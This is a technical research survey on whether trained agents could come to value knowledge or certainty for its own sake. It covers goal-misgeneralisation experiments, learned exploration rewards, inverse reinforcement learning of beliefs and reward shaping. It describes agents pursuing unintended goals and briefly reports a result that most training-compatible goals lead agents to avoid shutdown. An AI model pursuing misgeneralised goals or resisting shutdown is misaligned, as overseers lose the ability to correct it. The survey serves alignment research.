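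None of the five studies of confidence rewards tests for a lasting goal of certainty. They measure accuracy, answer length, entropy and the link between confidence and correctness. None gives a trained model an unfamiliar way to become more certain and then checks whether the model uses it even when doing so makes it perform worse on the task.

In the nearest result, Jin and colleagues took models trained on self-certainty and trained them on test results for 40 more steps. A model that switched after 50 steps reached 15.1% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as one trained on test results throughout. A model that switched after 105 steps reached 12.0%. The effect of the earlier reward therefore outlasted the reward, but a goal is not needed to explain this, because by step 105 the model's answers had become so alike that later training had little variety to select from.

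For a model with this history, an observer should also consider the hypothesis that the model prefers low entropy in its own next tokens, which is not on the list of belief-dependent rewards. A model with this preference would give short, formulaic answers even when evidence is freely available, whereas a model with an entropy penalty on its beliefs about the world would look for the evidence. Intuitor's training is some reason to raise the prior of the token hypothesis, and much less reason to raise that of the entropy penalty.

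## How a goal about knowledge could arise when information is only a means

Training can favour agents that find things out even if it never rewards certainty or learning, because success often requires finding something out first. A program that diagnoses patients, for example, has to order the test before it can name the disease. If success requires this kind of step in every training episode, an agent that wants only success earns the same reward as one that also wants the knowledge. Experiments with simpler goals show that in such cases training can produce a goal that its designers did not intend.

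### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

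Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it acts as if pursuing something other than the reward it trained on. Two conditions are necessary but not sufficient: training must be varied enough to teach real skills, and some other goal must correlate with the reward in training but diverge from it later. The agent is more likely to learn the other goal if it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent signs of progress.

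To separate goal misgeneralisation from incompetence, the researchers compare the explanation that an agent is pursuing some reward from a list with the explanation that it is following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point changed. Each reward on the list was for reaching one particular square, so the method could not have identified a goal about knowledge.

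### A sign and two doors

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the trained agent acts optimally in every state it visited during training. We can't distinguish between these goals from the training episodes. In CoinRun, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. The definition covers rewards over states the agent can see, but the same condition works for goals about knowledge if beliefs replace states.

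Suppose an agent faces two doors, and a prize is equally likely to be behind either. It gets a reward of 1 for opening the prize door and −1 for opening the other, and the episode ends when it opens a door. A sign on the wall shows which door has the prize, but going to read it reduces the reward by 0.1. Guessing earns 0 on average, while reading first earns 0.9. Training therefore favours an agent that reads the sign and opens the door it indicates.

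This behaviour is compatible with the goal of opening the prize door. It is also compatible with the goal of coming to know which door is right, but only because an agent that wanted nothing except that knowledge would not care which door it opened afterwards, and so could open the right one. Such an agent would be wrong half the time, and training would correct it. A more plausible alternative is an agent that values the prize and also gives a weight w to each nat of information. Reading the sign brings 0.693 nats, so this agent earns 0.9 + 0.693w by reading first, which beats guessing for any w above −1.3. The training episodes therefore fit an agent that values knowledge, one that is indifferent to it and one that mildly dislikes it.

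The goals lead to different behaviour when the knowledge is useless. Suppose the agent can see that the left door is jammed, so it has to open the right one whatever the sign says.

| Episode and plan | Wants the prize only | Wants the prize, with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both doors work: guess | 0 | 0 |
| Both doors work: read, then choose | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| Left door jammed: open the right door | 0 | 0 |
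| Left door jammed: read, then open the right door | −0.1 | 0.25 |

When the door is jammed, the first agent ignores the sign and the second reads it. The behavior changes at w = 0.144, where the value of the information equals the 0.1 penalty for reading.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training selects a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. With some further assumptions, they prove that most compatible goals would lead an agent to avoid being shut down in a new situation. Similar counting gives no useful answer about knowledge, because the result depends on the upper limit of w, which the training does not determine. If w is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1.3 and 1, the chance that it exceeds 0.144 is 37%. If the upper limit is 10, the chance is 87%. The CoinRun results also suggest that training does not select goals at random, since Langosco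 and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the training from different random starting points. The probability of each compatible goal depends on how easily a network learns it.

### Keys that nobody needs

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, Keys and Chests, is the closest parallel to wanting knowledge for itself. An agent moved through a maze where each key it picked up let it open one chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agents made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detours delayed the reward. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

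These agents treated a means as an end, and knowledge is also a means in the example with two doors. But a key is an object on the screen, while a network has to work out its belief from what it has seen and then attach value to the result. It might more easily come to value the visible sign than the knowledge the sign provides.

### Rewards that an outer loop discovers

One line of research finds something like curiosity emerging from training on the task alone. It starts with *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, in which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguish between the reward an agent learns from and the measure its designer judges it by. In nature, the measure would be reproductive success. An outer search tries many internal rewards, lets agents learn from each, and keeps the one whose agents do best by the designer's measure. The chosen reward can differ from that measure even when the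 search works perfectly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed internal reward can improve the performance of an agent with limited abilities.

The early searches tried rewards one by one and found only simple ones, such as a preference for certain objects. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search with a gradient method. Each "lifetime" begins with a new, untrained agent, which learns over many episodes using only the reward that a second network produces. The outer loop adjusts the second network to raise the total task reward that agents earn over their lifetimes.

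In one environment, Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stays in one place throughout each lifetime. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, then to go straight back to it. Two standard curiosity bonuses, one based on visit counts and one on prediction error, kept encouraging exploration after there was nothing left to find.

The learned reward follows the same pattern as information gain about the goal's location, which also falls to zero once the agent finds the goal. But a bonus for new places that switches off when the agent reaches the goal would produce the same behaviour, so the match does not prove that the reward depends on belief.

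In a second environment, three objects have values that stay fixed for an agent's lifetime. A's value is between −1 and 1, B's between −0.5 and 0, and C's between 0 and 0.5. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, so an agent that went by averages would never try A. But an agent that knows the values of A and C and picks the better one earns 0.396 on average. Agents trained with the learned reward tried A and C in the first few episodes, then repeatedly chose whichever was better, and avoided B throughout. Performance suffered when Zheng and colleagues gave the network that produces the reward only the current step instead of the agent's whole history, which a reward needs in order to track what the agent knows.

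These results show that selecting only for success at a task can produce a reward for exploring. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers built in a separate network that only supplied a reward. The researchers also tried RL², which trains a single network with a memory to earn as much task reward as possible over a lifetime. RL² performed better than the learned reward. It learned how to search without any reward for searching, and ordinary training is more like RL² in this respect.

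When Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement controls, new agents could still learn what to do from the learned reward, while the policies from RL² did poorly. An agent that has stored a goal can find new ways to reach it, which an agent that has stored only a way of behaving cannot do.

### When the reward itself mixes means and ends

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the designers gave the right reward. Designers can also confuse means and ends in the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses an example with three states to show how much harm a small confusion can do. The common state is worth 0. At each step there, the agent can try to leave, and it succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state worth −1, from which it can go on to a goal state worth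 M and then back to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer's reward for the intermediate state is M/20 = 5 instead of −1. The agent then earns 5 per step by staying there, compared with about 1.03 per step for going round. So it stays, and earns −1 per step by the true reward, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this effect once M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can only rarely visit high-reward states but can stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards them.

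Such mixtures can arise when a system learns a reward from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or dislike them but want to be healthy. Common methods treat her choice as evidence of immediate reward even when it reflects a benefit she expects later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting state, and judge them by where they lead, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant.

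The same confusion can turn an ordinary goal into a belief-dependent reward. In the example with two doors, an agent that knows the right door will earn 1, while an agent at even odds can expect 0.9, because it still has to read the sign. If p is the probability that the prize is on the left, the value of the belief is the larger of |2p − 1| and 0.9. This value is 1 when the agent is certain of either door and 0.9 at even odds, so it fails the linearity test. A reward learned from people who compared these situations would therefore favour certainty, even if everyone involved cared only about the prize.

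How much harm this does depends on the kind of belief-dependent reward. Suppose somebody hides the prize again each time the agent opens a door, the game never ends, and every step other than opening a door gives a reward of −0.1. An agent with a penalty of w per nat of uncertainty at each step averages 0.45 − 0.347w per step if it keeps reading and opening, and −0.1 if it reads once and then stands still. When w is above 1.59, standing still gives more reward, so the agent learns where the prize is and never collects it. An agent rewarded for information gain would keep opening doors, as it does in the Tiger problem.

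### Goals that outlast the training that produced them

Developers usually train large AI systems in several stages, so a goal learned in one stage matters only if it survives the later ones. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that navigate small mazes to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step. The researchers trained 298 agents, some on one goal and others on two in sequence, and some mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

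The agents' choices in these new mazes were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score for each object to three quarters of the pairs. Leaving out near ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency, since most of the pairs were new to the agents.

Early goals also persisted. An agent that learned to pursue blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

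Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which training raises the values of a goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose the level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red cross, red already supplies 2 of the 4, and training adds the missing 2 equally to red and cross. Red rises to 3 and cross to 1, while diamond stays at 2 because nothing lowers it. An agent trained only on the red cross would value red and cross at 2 each.

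The full model correctly predicted the preferred object from the training history alone in 87.7% of cases. A version that used only the last stage was correct in 77.3% of cases, and one that used every stage but ignored their order was correct in 87.1%. So including the earlier stages improved the predictions much more than including their order did.

If knowledge behaved like a colour or a shape, an early stage in which finding out always led to reward, or one that rewarded curiosity or the agent's own certainty, could create a preference that later stages would not remove. In the model, the value of something other than the goal falls when it competes with the goal during training, as the second object did in some mazes. Whether knowledge behaves like this is an open question. All the goals in the study were visible objects, and Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training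 run for each sequence of goals.

### Habits and the price of looking

The main argument against attributing a goal of knowledge to an agent is that simpler explanations usually fit its behavior as well. An agent that reads the sign when the left door is jammed may just have a habit of walking to the sign. An experimenter could test this by leaving the sign visibly blank and adding a window that shows where the prize is. An agent acting from habit would still go to the sign, while one that wanted to know where the prize was would go to the window.

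Even a goal about something visible is easy to misread. The CoinRun agents' goal may have been to reach the wall at the end of the level, or only to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting agents pass through the wall. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, the agent went through and kept going. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The part that chose the moves had learned something different from the part that estimated reward, so the system as a whole had no single goal.

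Training also discourages needless looking whenever looking reduces reward. If 2% of the training episodes have a jammed door, an agent with w = 0.5 loses 0.1 in each of them, or 0.002 per episode on average. This pressure is weak, but a little variety in training can have a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test.

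*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends a stronger remedy, which is to train the agent to minimise its largest regret. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns in an environment and the most it could have earned there. Standard training maximises average reward, so a rare environment has little effect. Minimising the largest regret would concentrate training on the jammed door, where the regret is 0.1 however rare the episode is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its grid worlds, current regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

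Neither kind of training would remove a mild preference for knowledge. An agent with w = 0.1 already ignores the sign when the door is jammed, so it makes no mistake for training to correct. A preference can survive training if it is too weak to make the agent look when the information is useless, even where the penalty for looking is smallest. If that penalty is 0.1, the limit on w is 0.144, and if it is 0.01, the limit is 0.014. If looking later carries no penalty, an agent with any positive w will start to look up information that has no practical use. Training might also teach the agent to skip the sign when a door is jammed without weakening its preference for knowledge anywhere else.

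### Forecasts without a demonstration

None of these experiments has shown a trained agent that pursues knowledge for its own sake. The agents in Keys and Chests pursued keys they had no use for, but keys are objects, not knowledge. Zheng and colleagues found a reward for exploring, but it was in the network that trained the agents, and the study did not test whether the agents kept exploring once that reward was gone.

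Some forecasters nevertheless consider such a goal plausible. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) lists goals that a hypothetical advanced AI system might acquire in training. For example, the system might come to want things that help with almost any task, such as knowledge, power and resources, for their own sake. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might develop a "curiosity drive" because learning important things is often useful, and something like boredom because highly repetitive situations are often traps. He objects, however, that such goals are rather specific compared with all the other things that go along with reward.

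Three forecasters gave probabilities of 50%, 80% and 50% that goals of this general kind would feature prominently in the system's behaviour. The category also includes any other stand-in for reward, such as a desire to raise a video game score. The forecasters gave no separate figure for knowledge, so their numbers are only upper limits on the chance that it becomes a goal in this way.

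## Reconstructing what the agent believed at each step

To fit a reward for certainty to an agent's behaviour, an analyst has to know how certain the agent was when it made each choice. Records of behaviour rarely include this. They may list the agent's actions and sensor readings, or only where it went. The agent sees only part of the world, and the analyst has to infer what it believed from that partial view. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes this problem from one in which the agent sees everything but the analyst's view is blocked.

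### Beliefs from a known model

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended inverse reinforcement learning to POMDPs. Their analyst knows how reliable the sensors are and everything else about the POMDP except its reward, and assumes that the observed expert acts optimally. To reconstruct the expert's beliefs from a record of actions and observations, the analyst starts from the expert's initial belief and applies Bayes' rule after each step. This requires no estimation because the known model supplies all the probabilities.

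The method models the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, averaged over the belief, and estimates the weights. It starts with guessed weights and uses a POMDP solver to find the best policy for them. It then looks for weights under which the expert outperforms that policy by the widest margin, solves for a new policy, and repeats until the new policy does about as well as the expert. The solver took 79% of the computing time on average.

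Choi and Kim judge a learned reward by the behaviour it produces, because comparing reward values directly can be misleading. Cutting the Tiger prize from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing the reward for listening from −1 to 3.05 is a smaller change by their distance measure but produces a different policy, which earns 1.02 instead of 1.93 under the true reward. They tested the method on five simulated problems, with 2,000 trajectories for each. Two of its three versions matched the expert's score in four problems. In the fifth, where a rover decides which rocks to sample, those two scored between 17.8 and 20.6, against the expert's 21.1.

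A method can match the expert's score without finding the expert's goal. In a problem called Heaven/Hell, the expert earns 1 for reaching heaven and −1 for reaching hell, but does not know which of two places is which until it visits a priest. When Choi and Kim gave the method the expert's complete policy, it learned a reward of 1 for every move along the expert's route, first to the priest and then to heaven. The resulting policy does as well as the expert, but the learned reward makes visiting the priest a goal in itself. If the priest moved, this reward would still send an agent to his old position. The method had a correct model of what the expert knew, so accurate beliefs are necessary for a good fit but not sufficient to identify the goal.

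### Agents with the wrong model

An agent may misjudge its own senses or what its actions do. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) allows for this. It calls an agent rational if it acts optimally according to its own model of the task, even if that model is wrong. Its method is meant for animals in neuroscience experiments. In the paper's example, a "firefly" flashes briefly in virtual reality, and the agent has to steer to where the firefly was and stop there, with only noisy cues about its own movement.

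The analyst has a record of states and actions and knows the general form of the task. The unknowns are parameters that can describe the reward, how the agent thinks the world responds to its actions, and how noisy it thinks its senses are. Solving a new POMDP for every candidate set of parameters would take too long, so Daptardar and colleagues train one neural network to cover them all. The network takes a set of parameters and a belief as input and outputs the best action for an agent with those parameters.

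The method then adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. At each adjustment, it fills in the agent's unrecorded observations with the most probable ones given the true state and recalculates the beliefs. Because of this shortcut, an agent that by chance received a misleading cue gets the same reconstructed belief as one that received a typical cue.

In tests on simulated agents, the method recovered how strongly the agents thought their controls moved them and how much random disturbance they expected. In the one-dimensional version of the task, the true values almost always fell within the 95% error bars. In the two-dimensional version, the reconstructed beliefs closely matched the agents' actual beliefs. None of the recovered parameters described the reward, so the tests show that the method can find an agent's assumptions when its goal is known. Finding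 both is harder, and according to the paper it is generally an ill-posed problem unless the analyst restricts the model enough.

### Beliefs behind unrecorded actions

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs less data. The analyst sees only the agent's path, such as the movement of a hand, and not its observations, beliefs or muscle commands. The analyst supplies formulas with unknown parameters for the dynamics, the belief update and the costs. The method then estimates the costs together with the noise in the agent's senses and movements.

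Because the belief is hidden, the method keeps a probability distribution over what the agent might believe. For each set of candidate parameters it predicts the agent's next position x and next belief b together, then adds up the probability of the position over all possible beliefs:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, ..., xₜ) = ∫ p(xₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | x₁, ..., xₜ) dbₜ₊₁

Each step's contribution to the likelihood is the probability of the position the agent reached. The method uses that position to update its distribution over the agent's possible beliefs before moving to the next step. If a hand veers left, for example, the agent probably believed the target was further left.

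For each of four simulated tasks, Straub and colleagues drew 100 sets of parameters and generated 50 paths from each. They compared their method with an earlier approach that does not model the agent's uncertainty. The table shows the median error as a fraction of the true value.

| Task | Method that tracks beliefs | Method without beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
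| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

Straub and colleagues' last experiment is close to the problem of detecting a goal about knowledge. An agent has to reach a target in a dark part of a room, and its sense of position becomes more accurate near a light. It may go to the light first to find out where it is, or because it likes being there. They simulated an agent with no liking for the light. Their method correctly attributed the detour to poor perception, while the method that doesn't model beliefs inferred a preference for that side of the room.

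This is one example, and the results in the appendix are less favourable. Across 100 sets of parameters, the two methods estimated the agent's liking for the light about equally well, and the method that tracks beliefs was less accurate about the target's position. It was clearly better at estimating the noise in the agent's perception. It also approximates beliefs by bell curves, so it would probably do badly with an agent whose belief is split between two distant possibilities, such as the robot that may be on the fourth floor or the seventh.

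### Where a reward for certainty enters the fit

In all these tests, the rewards and costs depend on states and actions. Even the liking for the light is a preference for a place. To test for a goal about knowledge, the analyst adds a belief term, such as a penalty of w per nat of entropy. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the probability of the recorded actions is then

Πₜ exp(c Q(bₜ, aₜ)) / Σₐ exp(c Q(bₜ, a))

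with

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) − w H(b) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′)

The entropy H(b) of the present belief is the same whatever the agent does next, so it cancels out of the first formula. The penalty affects behaviour only through V(b′), the value of the beliefs the agent expects to reach. The agent's own model of its sensor therefore affects behaviour by determining the present belief, the probability of each observation, and how far each observation would move the belief.

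Each method needs a different change to include the new term. Choi and Kim can treat negative entropy as another feature with a weight to estimate, but their solver stores a plan's value for each state and averages those values over the belief, which works only for rewards that are linear in the belief. The tangents or prediction actions used for rho-POMDPs would solve this. Daptardar and colleagues already train their network on beliefs, so they would only need to change the training reward. Straub and colleagues summarise each belief by its mean, but the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its spread, so they would have to track the spread as well. They suggest planners that do this for future work.

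Makino and Takeuchi (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*, show how to estimate the sensor and the reward together. They split the likelihood of a record into the probability of the agent's actions given what it observed and the probability of the observations given what it did. In a version of Tiger, they used 100 steps of behaviour to estimate the tiger's usual position, the accuracy of listening and the penalty for opening the tiger's door. Their estimates of how often listening was right when the tiger was on the left had a typical error of 0.05, compared with 0.15 to 0.19 for methods that used only the observations. The typical error for the penalty was about 20, against a true value of −100.

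These results assume that the agent knows how accurate its hearing is, so the recorded sounds are evidence about its beliefs as well as about the world. If the agent may be mistaken, we can still estimate the true accuracy from the sounds, but we can infer the accuracy it believes it has only from its actions. We also have to infer its reward from those same actions.

### An agent that underrates its sensor

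Suppose developers train a network on a version of Tiger in which listening is right 70% of the time, and an analyst then watches it play a version in which listening is right 85%. The network cannot detect the change, so it gives each sound too little weight. The payoffs are the usual ones, there is no discounting, and the game ends when the agent opens a door. The table compares the agent's confidence with that of an exact Bayesian.

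| Lead of one side over the other | Agent's belief (70% sensor) | Exact belief (85% sensor) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.970 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 0.999 |

An agent with exact beliefs does best by opening a door at a lead of three, with an expected score of 5.16, against 3.99 for stopping at two and 4.19 for stopping at four. (In the repeated game, a lead of two is best because a quick decision brings the next prize sooner.) The agent that underrates its sensor calculates expected scores of −4.43 for stopping at three, −2.94 at four and −3.71 at five, so it waits for a lead of four. This takes 5.7 listens on average, compared with 4.2 for the agent with exact beliefs.

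The analyst assumes that the agent's beliefs are exact, takes the usual payoffs as given, and adds a reward of w for each nat of information gained. By the exact calculation, waiting for a lead of four instead of three lowers the expected score by 0.97 and reduces the final entropy from 0.034 to 0.008 nats. An agent would make this trade only if it valued a nat at 37 points or more, and above about 224 points it would wait for a lead of five. The analyst therefore infers that the agent strongly values certainty, when in fact it cares only about the doors. At 37 points per nat, learning for certain where the tiger is, a gain of 0.693 nats, would be worth 25.6 points, more than twice the prize.

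An analyst who allows only world-state rewards makes a different mistake. With exact beliefs, a lead of four is also the best policy for an agent whose penalty for opening the tiger's door is between about 316 and 1,790, instead of 100. If the analyst also lets the agent's belief about its sensor's accuracy vary, the true explanation becomes one of the candidates, but the behaviour doesn't identify it. With the usual payoffs, any assumed accuracy from 60% to 76% produces the same stopping rule. Some combinations of belief and reward produce exactly the same behaviour, so the analyst needs evidence about the beliefs from another source.

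### Fitting the agent's mistakes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer a person's beliefs about how the world works from tasks whose goals are already known. They look for the beliefs that would make the person's actions close to optimal in those tasks. They then assume that the person has the same mistaken beliefs in a new task, and infer the goal there. One known task is not enough, because any action would seem optimal to a person who believed that every action led straight to the goal. Using several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation.

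In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning could not find the rewards of users who misunderstood the controls, but it found them accurately once it used estimates of the rules those users believed. Estimating rules and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the rules first. Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The researchers estimated that the players acted as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The players landed successfully more often when a program used this estimate to translate their inputs into the movements they seemed to intend.

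The errors in this study were about what actions do, not how reliable sensors are, but an analyst could fit a mistaken belief about a sensor in the same way. The method is harder to apply to a trained network because it requires a known goal. People can be told what to aim for in Lunar Lander, whereas the network's goal is what the analyst is trying to find out. Suppose an agent has exact beliefs and values information at 40 points per nat. It waits for a lead of four, and an analyst who assumes that it wants only the prize would conclude that it thinks its hearing is at most 76% accurate. The analyst would then have mistaken a real preference for certainty for a false belief about the sensor.

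The analyst can avoid this by estimating the sensor in a task where a preference for certainty cannot affect the choice. For example, the agent hears a fixed list of sounds and then either opens the favoured door or leaves with nothing. Either way, it then learns where the tiger was, so any reward for information is the same for both choices. At a lead of two, an agent with exact beliefs expects 6.7 points from the door and opens it, while an agent that thinks its hearing is 70% accurate expects −7.1 and leaves. An agent with exact beliefs and a much greater fear of the tiger might also leave, so the analyst would still have to vary the payoffs to tell the two apart.

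### Reading beliefs from inside the network

If the agent is a neural network, the analyst can also look for the belief in its internal activity, usually with a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the tiger's position, from that activity. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst found that as recurrent networks learned partially observable tasks, their memory came to share more information with the exact belief about the parts of the state that mattered for the task, and less with the belief about the parts that didn't. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences produced by simple hidden processes, and recovered the exact beliefs about those processes from the networks' activity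 with a linear map.

The first result affects which rewards are worth fitting. If a network has discarded what it saw about an irrelevant part of the world, it has no belief about that part that a reward for certainty could depend on. An analyst who used the exact belief would credit the network with knowledge it no longer has.

But a probe can succeed even if the agent's own beliefs are not exact. Suppose the agent that underrates its sensor stores its belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the tiger is on the left. Each sound from the left adds 0.847 to this number, where an exact Bayesian would add 1.735. A probe trained to predict the tiger's true position in the 85% version will multiply the stored number by about 2.05. After one sound, the probe returns a probability of 0.85, although the agent acts on 0.70. The probe has measured how much can be inferred about the tiger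 from the network's memory. A reward fitted using the probe's output would therefore show the same false taste for certainty as before.

If the network also predicts its next observation, those predictions are better evidence of its belief. After one sound from the left, an agent that treats its hearing as 85% accurate should predict another with probability 0.745, while one that treats it as 70% accurate should predict another with probability 0.58. The analyst can also change the stored number and see whether the agent opens a door sooner. If it does, the agent's choice depends on that number, which a probe alone cannot establish.

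Even a correctly decoded belief gives only bₜ, the belief at the moment of choice. To calculate Q, the analyst also needs the beliefs the agent expects to reach. One way to get them is to copy the network, give each copy a different possible next sound, and decode the belief again. The analyst then weights the results by the probability the agent itself gives each sound, because using the true 85% would put the analyst's model of the sensor back into the fit.

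## Which belief-dependent goals behaviour cannot reveal

Even if an analyst has correctly reconstructed everything an agent believed, behaviour cannot reveal some rewards over beliefs, because an agent with them makes the same choices as it would without them. Others lead to the same choices as a different reward over beliefs, or as an ordinary goal combined with a mistaken belief. No test can distinguish explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation, so the analyst should identify such explanations before designing a test.

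### Bonuses that cancel

Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, and a badly chosen one can change what the agent learns to do. In early attempts, as Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that earned a bonus in one area could profit by returning there again and again, because leaving carried no penalty. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds to each step from s to s′ the bonus

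γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. The agent earns the potential of a state on entering it and gives it back on leaving. In an endless problem the bonuses cancel. The potential of the state after the first step enters the total once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), and the same happens at every later step. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which the agent cannot affect, so the same behaviour stays optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: unless one knows something about the environment's rules, no other kind of bonus is safe.

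The theorem also covers agents that cannot see the state, because a POMDP is an MDP in which the belief takes the place of the state. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, defined potentials over beliefs, including one that measures how certain the agent is. If the potential is minus the entropy, the bonus is

H(b) − γH(b′)

Over an endless run, this reward adds up to H(b₀), the entropy of the starting belief, whatever the agent does, even though it looks like a reward for learning because it is larger when uncertainty falls.

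An agent's mistakes do not reveal the bonus either. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove that shaping changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount. If the potential is negative entropy, Q(b, a) rises by H(b) for every action a. This amount cancels out of the Boltzmann formula, so a noisy agent makes each mistake equally often with or without the bonus. This holds in every environment that never ends, so an analyst can leave the bonus out of the hypothesis class without losing anything.

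### What is left of information gain

Plain information gain, H(b) − H(b′), lacks the factor γ, and the difference is visible:

H(b) − H(b′) = [H(b) − γH(b′)] − (1 − γ)H(b′)

The bracketed term is the bonus that cancels, leaving a penalty of 1 − γ for each nat of uncertainty that remains after the step. At γ = 0.95, an agent rewarded for information gain acts exactly like one penalised 0.05 per step for each nat of remaining uncertainty.

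In one example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. The agent can look at it once, at any step, or not at all. The table gives the discounted totals at γ = 0.95.

| When the agent looks | Bonus H(b) − γH(b′) | Information gain H(b) − H(b′) | Penalty of 0.05 per nat left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| After waiting ten steps | 0.693 | 0.415 | −0.278 |
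| Never | 0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

The bonus is worth the same in every row, so the agent that receives it would give up nothing to look at the bit. The last two columns differ by 0.693 in every row, so they rank the plans identically. The agent in either of those columns would give up to 0.693 to see the bit now instead of never, and up to 0.035 to see it one step sooner.

An analyst who fits weights for both information gain and the entropy penalty cannot tell from the data how much each contributes. A weight of 1 on information gain alone, a weight of 0.05 on the penalty alone, and weights of 0.5 and 0.025 together all predict the same choices. The weights are also easy to misread because they are on different scales. An agent with a penalty of 1 per nat would lose 13.9 by never looking at the bit, so it would give up 20 times as much to see it as an agent with a weight of 1 on information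 gain.

The result applies to the change in entropy from one step to the next, not to the measure that leads an agent to keep throwing a die and looking at it. With the step-to-step measure and γ = 0.95, throwing the die and then looking at it loses 0.09 in total, which is the penalty for one step of not knowing, so the agent doesn't throw it.

The factor in the bonus also has to match the agent's discount. Suppose a designer uses H(b) − 0.9H(b′) and the agent plans with γ = 0.95. This leaves a reward of 0.05 per step for each nat of uncertainty the agent keeps. With the hidden bit, never looking earns 1.386 and looking at once earns 0.693, so the agent avoids learning even though the bonus seems to reward it.

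The remainder is largest when γ is 0 and the agent cares only about the next step. In *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022) simulated an insect that searches for the source of a smell by following rare whiffs on the wind. They compared a near-optimal policy for reaching the source with infotaxis, a rule that always makes the move with the largest immediate expected information gain. Averaged over a range of starting points, the near-optimal searcher took 39.1 more steps than the direct route, and infotaxis took 75.5 more. Infotaxis often flew in broad arcs or spirals, while the near-optimal searcher tended to fly upwind first.

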